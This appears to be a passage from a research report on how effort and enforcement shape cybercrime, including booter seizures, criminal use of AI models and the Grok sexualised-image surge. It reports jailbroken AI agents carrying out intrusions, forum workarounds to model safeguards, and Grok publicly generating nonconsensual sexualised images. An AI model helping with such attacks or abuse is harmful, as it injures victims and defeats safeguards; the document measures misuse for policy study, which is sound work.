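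Only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to figures from Brunt and colleagues that Collier and colleagues cite. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy likewise found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that users of regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Krebs on Security (2017) reports that attacks through vDOS fell by about 40%, from a peak of just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000.

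If every customer had used PayPal, and the 11% who switched had been typical, attacks should have fallen by 89%. They fell by less, either because the heaviest users were more willing to switch or because new customers and people who had always paid in other ways made up much of the difference. The first explanation would fit the pattern after the 2022 seizures.

This is much better evidence for Alexander's idea of trivial inconveniences than his anecdotes about rebates. People who were willing to break the law and pay for it gave up a service because paying had become a nuisance. But the 40% figure compares the busiest recorded month with the last one, and the attack records are incomplete. Some customers may have switched to a booter that still took PayPal. Others may have associated paying in Bitcoin with real criminals and been deterred by repugnance as much as by effort.

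### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency ran Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and did not make booters any harder to use.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, with both counts set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend had a slope of 3.2 and the American trend had a slope of 5.3. While the adverts ran, the British slope dropped to −0.1 and the American slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August 2018, then spiked and began to grow again.

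The comparison assumes that British customers mostly attack British targets, which is reasonable if many of them are quarrelling with people they play games with. A more serious problem is that a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS the same month the adverts began. But one case is unlikely to have held attacks flat for half a year, and American users presumably read about it too.

Later results are less impressive. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) used a difference-in-differences design to evaluate seven European campaigns from 2021 and 2022. Vu and colleagues describe the effects as mixed and short-term. The British campaign may have benefited from being new, or from reaching people who thought booters were legal, a mistake that can only be corrected once.

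The adverts show that many customers were marginal actors, because a sentence on a screen was enough to change their minds. They don't show that effort had held people back, since they changed only the perceived risk. A study of any new tool has to allow for both explanations. If a company makes its product harder to misuse and warns users about the law at the same time, either change could cause a fall in misuse.

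### Police action since 2025

In a Europol-supported operation against DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, on 13 April 2026, police in 21 countries arrested four people, took down 53 web addresses and sent more than 75,000 warnings to identified users, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions. Europol had obtained details of more than three million user accounts from seized databases. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), Europol says the campaign has entered a "prevention phase", with new search adverts, the removal of booters from search results, and warnings posted on the blockchains that customers use to pay.

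The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations* (2026), which announced the American part of the operation, concedes that booters "have continued to proliferate" because they offer a low barrier to entry. The department used nearly the same words when it seized nine booter addresses in 2025.

NightmareStresser shows how long a booter can last. American authorities seized one of its addresses in 2022, but the service was still running when they seized it again in September 2026. Security experts estimate that it had more than 550,000 users. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that it had carried out hundreds of attacks since 2022, whereas Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands. Markovic's figure is far more believable for a site with that many users.

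Some booters' customers may still have given up. The security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but the attacks reached new highs in intensity, according to Woollacott's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026). This pattern would be expected if casual customers had left and committed attackers had stayed, but the April operation came more than halfway through the period. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities had also dismantled four networks of more than three million hijacked devices that were behind record-breaking attacks, as Krebs on Security (2026) reports. Nobody has separated the effects of these operations from each other or from ordinary fluctuation.

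Vu and colleagues argue that turning these attacks from a mass crime into one committed by skilled individuals would alone be a policy success. That seems right for schoolchildren and gamers, the usual victims of casual attacks. The change would help much less for a hospital or bank that has to worry about skilled attackers.

### Phishing sites, rented malware and ransomware

Other criminals rent or sell the parts of more profitable crimes. A phishing kit contains a ready-made imitation of a login page, and ransomware groups let customers use their file-locking software in return for a share of the ransom. These suppliers also recover from police action. Vu and colleagues report that the ransomware group LockBit resurfaced one week after a coordinated international operation against it. They say that such operations, like the removal of phishing websites, help but don't solve the problem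 for long.

StealC, a rented program that steals passwords, has had a similar history. It was one of three malware services that Europol and national police forces acted against in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). In November they acted against it again, along with other programs that give ransomware gangs a way into company networks (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The drop from 27 million credentials to 6.4 million mostly reflects what the police happened to find each time, so it is weak evidence of progress.

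A supplier's return is a poor measure of whether a closure failed. All the booter sites seized in the second wave came back, as did more than half of those seized in the first, but the revived sites had lost most of their visitors. LockBit's customers may have been equally slow to trust it again. To find out, researchers would need counts of ransomware attacks comparable to the decoy servers' counts of DDoS attacks. Ransomware attacks are harder to count because many victims have reasons to keep quiet.

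Ransomware customers also have more to gain than someone who wants to win a video game, so they should be willing to put up with more trouble. The booter results probably overstate how many of them a closure would deter.

### When someone publishes the tool

Closing an attack service does not necessarily reverse the full effect of introducing it. Most customers of booters had probably never considered an attack before these services appeared. By the time the police close a booter, its customers know that such services exist and which chat channel will announce the new address. The closure restores some of the effort an attack requires, but customers keep this knowledge, so the resulting fall in attacks may reflect only a fraction of those that the service originally added.

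Publishing an attack program lowers effort more directly. In September 2016 someone used Mirai, a program that takes over poorly secured internet devices, to launch what was then reportedly the largest DDoS attack on record. Its author posted the source code on HackForums at the end of that month, apparently to have an innocent explanation for possessing it. Three weeks later, attackers used Mirai for an even larger attack on the internet company Dyn, causing outages at Twitter, Netflix and many other sites.

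The sequence suggests that publication did harm, but Mirai had produced a record attack before its release, and the Dyn attack might have happened anyway. Counting how many separate groups used the program before and after its release would be a better test. The decoy servers can't provide that count because they record a different type of attack. HackForums also closed its booter marketplace a week after the Dyn attack, so any change in total attacks that autumn has at least two possible causes.

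Researchers face a similar difficulty with *exploit code*, a working program that takes advantage of a known flaw in other software. Attackers may exploit flaws with published code more often simply because popular software attracts both attackers and people who write such programs. In an invented set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are in popular software and 900 are in obscure software. Someone publishes code for 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. Attackers exploit 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, whether or not code is available.

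Attackers would exploit about 26% of the 170 flaws with published code and about 6% of the 830 without it. Published code would appear to make an attack four times as likely, even though it had no effect.

Comparing flaws in equally popular software would remove this error. An even better test is whether attacks on a flaw jump on the day the code appears, compared with similar flaws that have no published code. Even then, someone might publish the code because attacks had already begun, and the news coverage might attract attackers who then write their own. Defenders can also use the code to test their systems, so its release might lead to more attempts but fewer successful ones.

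Time matters especially here because fewer computers remain vulnerable as people install the fix. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the fix each week. An attacker who needs four weeks to write a program will find only about 6% of the original targets still vulnerable, while one who can download it on the first day will find nearly all of them.

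## What criminals have done with AI: forum records and case reports

Evidence on how criminals use AI models comes mainly from researchers who read hacking and fraud forums, and from accounts of particular offenders published by AI companies, police and journalists. The forums suggest that AI has not helped beginners much so far, but the case reports describe people with modest skills breaking into dozens of organisations.

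### What the forum researchers read

The largest forum study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2019 study of booter seizures. The researchers searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it). They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025.

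They used three methods to choose threads for close reading. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across topics that a computer model had identified. An AI model then selected 2,603 threads that it classed as about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About four-fifths of the threads the AI model picked were relevant, but Hughes and colleagues warn that this sample alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. It was full of long discussions about coding with AI, which were rare on the forums as a whole. Other uses were far more common in the random samples. Case reports have the same weakness, because someone chose each case as a striking use of AI.

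### Why beginners gained so little

Many forum users asked for free access to "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from these products or built working tools with them. People who said they had developed one of the products called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues also summarise a study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which found very little successful use of custom criminal models.

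Skilled users benefited more from ordinary chatbots. They used them instead of search engines and reference sheets, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Several said that someone who can't program won't know which part of the code has failed or what to ask the model to fix.

Hughes and colleagues think beginners gained little from AI mainly because a lack of technical skill had seldom held them back. Most cybercriminals already relied on scripts, templates and rented services made by others. Beginners also learn from each other and want company and status, which a chatbot can't give them. Much of the work in a criminal business is dull administration, such as dealing with customers and withdrawing the money.

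AI spread furthest in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites that collect advertising money, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even in these schemes, earnings fell as more people produced the same material. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

By contrast, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found few mentions of AI in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. Only 0.30% of the 373,024 posts and comments searched mentioned it, and 62% of those mentions came from the hacking community. The community about banks had three mentions and the one about money laundering had five. Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of the content mentioned AI, though Sundriyal and colleagues write that it "saturates" the communities where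 people share knowledge.

Fraudsters may use AI without mentioning it on forums, because someone who uses a chatbot to translate a scam letter has no reason to announce it. Counting forum mentions is therefore a poor way to test whether AI has helped fraud more than hacking.

### After January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. If they searched in the same way, the number of new matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. Some of that rise may be spurious, because the search terms included broad words such as "model" and "prompt", and the collection may have added new forums.

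Hughes and colleagues read 575 threads from the extended sample. Coding with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had become normal on the forums, as it had in the software industry. People still used it mostly for ordinary programming, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. They describe the help from AI as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". Prices for software work were falling, and some fraudsters were doing low-paid manual jobs to top up their income.

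Many users announced that they had finished a program with AI help and then complained that they could not make money from it. Cornish's idea of a binding step predicts this, because AI had made it easier to write the program but not to find customers or victims.

### Safeguards and the price of a forbidden output

From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards on mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to limit large-scale misuse by beginners, but not enough to stop determined attackers.

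This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that beginners also got little out of models sold as having no safeguards, which suggests that safeguards weren't the main reason beginners failed at hacking. But those models were generally weaker, and a strong model without safeguards might have been more useful. The conclusion is more convincing for sexual images of real people, because an untrained user can get a finished picture from a single request.

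Hughes and colleagues found a 2023 advert on one forum offering fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, with discounts for larger orders. They suggest researchers could track such prices to measure how well safeguards work. If a mainstream product made the pictures for free, hardly anyone would pay for them, so a price above zero is some evidence that safeguards still make them harder for some people to get. A dollar is only three minutes' pay for someone who earns $20 an hour, so having to find and trust a seller may have deterred more people than the price did.

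The price of a forbidden picture could also fall because computing gets cheaper. To allow for this, researchers could subtract the price of a similar permitted picture. Suppose a permitted picture costs 10 cents and a forbidden one $1, and a year later they cost 2 cents and 50 cents. The premium for the forbidden picture has fallen from 90 cents to 48, which cheaper computing alone would not explain. Weaker safeguards might explain it, but so might more competition between sellers.

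Advertised prices may also differ from what people pay, and some sellers take the money and deliver nothing. A bigger problem is that the market would disappear if safeguards failed completely, because nobody would need a seller, or if they worked perfectly, because no seller could supply the pictures. Researchers would need to test the models directly to tell which had happened.

### What the companies report

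In August 2025 Anthropic reported that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". In one case it described, criminals used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations in a month. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, thought AI had helped the criminals more with speed and scale than with knowledge.

Amazon drew the same conclusion about an attacker who used AI to break into firewalls in dozens of countries, according to TechCentral.ie. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. The defences evidently protected those targets but may not have reduced the total number of break-ins.

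Other cases fit the finding from forum records that AI helps with high-volume fraud. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* describes a shop that used AI to check the stolen payment cards it sold, and a service that wrote fluent romance-scam messages for scammers who did not speak the victim's language well.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and breached at least 14. Suspected affiliates of an extortion group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is plausible, but the company has no comparison group to test the claim.

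Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse". The report doesn't give the number of people who tried something similar and failed, and it can't show how many attackers used another company's model or no model at all. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

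Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their data can't show this because they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. It is still informative that more of these people used Claude inside a victim's network, not just to prepare an attack.

They also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (*r* = 0.28), so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The sample makes skill look less important than it is, because everyone in it had done enough to get banned and leave a detailed record. A beginner who asked for help and made no progress would rarely be included. The weak correlation therefore need not contradict the forum finding that skilled people benefit most.

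### One hacker, before and after

In October 2026, South Korean police announced the arrests of seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations and demanding money from 38 of them. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the alleged ringleader, aged 32, began using an AI coding agent and an automated intrusion-testing tool at the end of August.

| Period | Organisations breached | Rate per month |
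|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to late August 2026, before the AI tools | About 30 | About 2.5 |
| 31 August to 13 October 2026, with the AI tools | 60 | About 41 |

The rate rose about 16-fold. Because the table covers a single offender, differences in motive and basic skill between people can't explain the rise. But he may also have worked longer hours or chosen easier targets, and the police may have found recent break-ins easier to reconstruct than old ones. Even if the AI tools had only a quarter of the apparent effect, they would have quadrupled the rate at which he broke into organisations.

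The ringleader in this case had no formal training in computing, but he had spent about three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, describes the case as showing that anyone can hack with AI, because he lacked formal training. He told investigators that he had learned from online videos and blogs, but The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that, according to the police, he picked up his skills at the company.

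The case therefore shows what AI can do for an experienced offender who was already breaking into networks. In the threshold model, he is a committed actor who can make more attempts because each one takes less time. The case gives little evidence about whether AI attracts new offenders. A month later, the FBI warned that other criminals were using the same automated tool and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours (Knutsson, 2026, *FBI warns AI hackers can breach systems in under 3 hours*).

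### Teenagers and amateurs

The evidence on less experienced attackers is more limited. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) describes a boy in Japan who allegedly used ChatGPT to write software for an attack on an anime company. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT helped him, but he might have found a ready-made program without it. Teenagers were attacking companies long before chatbots existed. Kashif's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026) describes a more ambitious amateur, but no one has counted the amateurs who tried the same thing and failed.

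A hacker reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50, or less than 50 cents each, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). That figure leaves out the hacker's time and whatever he had to learn first.

One case gives a rough idea of the time involved. The security company SOCRadar reconstructed a nine-day campaign against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. In *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, Faisal attributes the campaign to a man with almost no technical skill. He typed 1,801 instructions in plain French and left the technical work to an AI agent. That is about 200 instructions a day, or more than three hours of work a day if each took a minute. AI greatly reduced the skill he needed, but the campaign still took time and persistence.

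SOCRadar found the campaign because its operator had left his records on an open server. Skilled criminals are probably less likely to make that mistake, so investigators who find cases this way will tend to see the least skilled offenders.

### The newest totals

In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI, with losses of over $893 million, according to figures cited by Sundriyal and colleagues. Those losses equal about 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber-enabled crime the year before. The count depends on victims recognising that a criminal used AI, and it includes frauds that would have happened without AI.

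Luu and Samuel, whom Hughes and colleagues also cite, found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and abusive internet addresses increased after ChatGPT's release, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that changed. Link11 measured a fall in denial-of-service attacks in early 2026, just as AI coding was spreading on the forums, but this doesn't show that AI reduced crime. One suspect was 15 and another was 32, which is too little data to show a trend in the ages of the people arrested.

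A difference-in-differences study could provide better evidence by comparing scam messages in English with those in a language that few foreign criminals write well, such as Hungarian. If AI translation mattered, the number of Hungarian messages should have grown faster after good chatbots became available.

### How both records can be right

The forum study and the case reports may both be accurate. In an invented example, 9,000 beginners and 1,000 skilled people try to break into companies with AI help. If one in 300 beginners and one in 20 skilled people succeed, that makes 30 successful beginners and 50 successful skilled people.

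A reader of the forums would find that almost every beginner had failed, even though beginners carried out 38% of the successful attacks. If each of the 30 successful beginners broke into 14 companies, as the amateur in Kashif's article did, they would still have 420 victims between them.

The two records also cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and found no credible account of AI discovering new security flaws. Anthropic reports that a Chinese-speaking espionage group, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a security product. Such a group has little reason to discuss its work on an open forum.

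Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, the forums would by now have a market in AI attack tools and guides. The argument is reasonable, but free software weakens it. Anthropic reports that several attackers used publicly available programs that let an AI model carry out much of an attack, and few people will pay a forum seller for something they can download. The forum data also end in July 2026, seven weeks before the South Korean hacker started using his AI tools.

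The forum users who benefited from AI said it saved them time, and in the case reports, Amazon, Anthropic and ASIS International also emphasise speed and scale. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* presents the opposing view that beginners benefit most. It relies mainly on the opinion of a security company's product head, who reasons that beginners gain more because they start from nothing. But beginners also have more left to learn, and many may give up before they finish.

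There is thus fairly good evidence that AI lets some existing offenders attack many more targets, but only weak evidence that it has created many new offenders. However, forum records and case reports are likely to miss new offenders. Someone who uses a chatbot but would never join a hacking forum would not appear in either until he did something serious enough for a company or the police to notice.

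## Sexualised images made with Grok: a barrier removed and partly restored

Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok answers requests on X in public, so researchers can count misuse by people who would never join a criminal forum. In late December 2025, Grok made it much easier to produce sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Within about two weeks, X had made it harder again. This is the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on how effort affects AI misuse, although other things changed too.

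### Four steps become one

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making such pictures into four steps. The abuser had to find a tool, get a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere else.

Tools for making sexualised images of people were once hard to find and use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) says that early face-swap programs required a lot of technical expertise. Then came "nudify" websites, which sell a finished picture to anyone who uploads a photograph. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of 20 such sites by Gibson and colleagues, and conclude that the barrier has become "remarkably low". Almost anyone with a photograph and a little money could therefore already get these images before Grok offered them.

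Grok removed most of the remaining effort. A user could reply to someone's post and ask Grok to alter the photograph in it, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. The user didn't have to find a photograph or an audience, and the audience often included the victim. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all under somebody else's post.

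Combining the steps also removed the pause between making a picture and publishing it, when an angry user might have had second thoughts.

An invented example shows how saving a few minutes could matter. Suppose making a picture takes 15 minutes on a nudify site, which anyone could already use, and 15 seconds with a reply to Grok. In the threshold model's first group, whose median limit was 2 hours, 92% would already accept the 15-minute task, so the saving would change little. But many people who made these pictures may have been idly curious or joining in what they saw as a joke. If their median limit were one minute, with the same spread, 3.6% would do the 15-minute task and 82% would do the 15-second one, about 23 times as many.

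### From 300,000 images to over four million

X gave users a new feature for altering real photographs on 29 December, according to The Independent. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted 311,762 images that Grok posted on X in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

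Those totals include harmless pictures. To estimate how many were sexualised, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content. They also checked some of the results by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The campaign group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

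With a random sample that large, chance should shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The definition of a sexualised image matters far more. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the requests. Its total therefore includes pictures of invented people and pictures that people requested of themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that adult performers were using the trend to attract attention.

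So 3 million is not a count of abusive images. But if only one in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, that would still be 300,000 in 11 days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work to make than a picture.

### Ease, publicity and permission

The trend had started before Musk joined in. The Quint traces it to 27 December, when one user began asking Grok to reduce the clothing in other people's pictures, and reports that Grok had received hundreds of such requests by 30 December.

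Still, the new feature does not seem to have produced the full surge by itself, at least not immediately. It was available for the last two of the nine days before Musk's posts. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 images on those two days, that would be about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the later average of 489,000. The numbers may have risen after 31 December just because people took a few days to hear about the feature, but Musk's posts must have spread the news faster.

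In the threshold model's terms, *A*, the share of people who had the act in mind, rose just after the effort fell, much as it did in the Kia thefts. The two changes are harder to separate in Grok's case because every request and its result were visible to anyone reading the thread, who could then copy the request. Bouchaud describes several users making one abusive request after another under a single teenager's post.

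People may also have taken the pictures to mean that such requests were allowed. Grok was an official product, it complied in public, and Musk, who owned the site, was posting bikini pictures himself. He warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but a user who saw thousands of these pictures stay online had little reason to believe him. The British adverts about booters suggest that beliefs about what is allowed can affect misuse even when the effort stays the same.

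Lastly, a public reply rewarded the user in a way that a private picture did not, by letting him humiliate the victim in front of others or amuse his friends. Some abusers did not want the replies to be public. Indicator quotes one who was presumably more committed than most of the people using Grok under women's posts. He complained that they would spoil it for everyone, and that it "should be done in private groups".

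Grok's history also suggests that making pictures easy to generate wasn't enough to cause the surge on X. xAI had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content the previous summer, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). The surge came months later, once people could alter someone's photograph where she had posted it. Private use of the app may have been high all along, but outsiders can't count it.

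### What the paywall did

On 8 January, or 9 January by most accounts, X limited Grok's image-making to paying subscribers. The feature had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Subscriptions started at $8 a month, less than half an hour's pay at $20 an hour.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, had counted Grok's output over 24 hours earlier that week. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or 85% of everything Grok made (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, though it is unclear from the report whether that figure is combined or per site. After the paywall, Oh's figure was roughly 1,500 an hour, or 60% of the output. The source for that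 second count is weak, an unsigned news summary from The Gentle Light, *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*. But The Hill's *Musk’s Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* also describes a noticeable decline on the first day.

If both of Oh's counts are right, the *misuse rate* (the number of harmful uses in a given time) fell by about 78%. The *misuse share* (harmful uses as a percentage of all uses) fell only from 85% to 60%, so anyone who looked at the share alone would have missed most of the improvement.

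This closely fits a separate figure in AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, which reports that verified users, mostly subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If every free user had stopped and every subscriber had carried on as before, output would have fallen by 78%. The match is partly coincidence, because Oh's figures imply that Grok's total output fell by only 68%. Still, it suggests that few free users were willing to pay $8 to keep making these images.

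Requiring payment added effort, but it also made users easier for the police to identify, because subscribers have card details on file. Some free users may have stopped because of that risk. According to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*, the paywall also had gaps, which makes the size of the fall more striking.

The barrier was only partly restored. Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised images an hour, or 36,000 a day, slightly more than the 35,000 images of every kind it had posted on an average day before Musk's posts. If subscribers had made 22% of those earlier images, their daily output had risen from about 7,600 to 60,000. The paywall had cost them nothing, and the new feature had made image-making easier for them only near the end of the earlier period. Publicity, imitation and the sense of permission probably explain much of that eightfold rise.

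### The second set of restrictions

On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to subscribers too, and X added blocks in countries where such images are illegal, according to DW.

AI Forensics provides the best before-and-after comparison of the misuse share because it used the same measure both times. Between 25 December and 1 January, around half of the images in its sample showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% did. Most of the drop came before the announcement, so xAI had probably already changed how Grok responded. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that Grok had begun refusing more requests, or answering them with tamer pictures, even for subscribers.

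Part of the decline, including the fall after the paywall, might have happened without any restrictions. Indicator predicted at the time that the requests would "probably peter out" as the trend faded. But fads rarely lose three-quarters of their volume in a few days, just when the product becomes harder to use.

The January restrictions covered Grok's public account on X but not its separate app and website, so some users may also have moved there. On 19 January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, Desmarais reports. If fewer than 10% of Grok's public replies on X were sexualised five days earlier, most of these conversations presumably came from elsewhere. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the users had moved from X or had used the app all along.

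A picture that stays in an app does less harm than one under the victim's own post. It would therefore still be an improvement if users moved from making these pictures in replies to making them in the app, unless they then posted the pictures themselves.

### Why 65% and 3% measure different things

Fontana and colleagues provide the most careful measurement, but they started late. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

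It is tempting to conclude that misuse fell from 65% to 3%, but the two numbers have different definitions.

| Dates | Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Bouchaud | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images, real or invented, with or without consent | 65% |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
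| After the paywall | Oh, in The Gentle Light | "Harmful" images | About 60% |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one | About 3% |

If a woman asked Grok to invent a model in a swimsuit, the image would count towards the 65% but not the 3%. The human reviewer alone removed 42% of the cases the AI model had flagged. If a similar reviewer had checked the Center's sample, the 65% would have been lower too, but there is no way to know by how much.

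The samples also differ. The Center sampled images from the peak of the craze, when anyone could use the feature, while Fontana and colleagues sampled conversations after the restrictions, when only subscribers could. They also lost 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed the worst ones. If all of those had been abusive, the abusive share would rise to 5.8%, so the missing images can't explain the gap with January.

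They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether misuse rose or fell. Their sample can't provide a misuse rate either, because they collected about 60,000 conversations a day regardless of how many took place. But only 2.5% of the conversations produced an image, whereas Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for one. Some of those requests will have failed, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people were using Grok for pictures much less.

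The users who remained fit the idea that obstacles mostly deter less committed people. Of the 839 people responsible for the confirmed cases, 170 had more than one, and together they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%. But nobody has published comparable figures for January, so misuse may have been just as concentrated then.

Users also seem to have adapted to what Grok would refuse. Requests for swimwear, which had started the trend, made up only about 5% of the confirmed cases. The rest involved other alterations, some of which X's blocks evidently missed.

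### A law that left the tools alone

The United States had already tried a different approach with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and the site MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether activity on three other sites fell after these events.

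The researchers compared each section devoted to fake sexual images with a synthetic control, the method used in the Wisconsin gun study. They built each control from other pornographic sections on the same site and ran the comparison for 23 weeks. To judge whether a gap between a section and its control was unusual, they repeated the comparison for the other sections and ranked the results.

| Section and measure | Weekly difference from expected | Rank |
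|---|---|---|
| 4chan request board: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

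Activity clearly rose in five of the seven comparisons and did not clearly fall in any. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this mainly as users moving between sites, but that can't be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last months, but probably not by enough to account for the increase.

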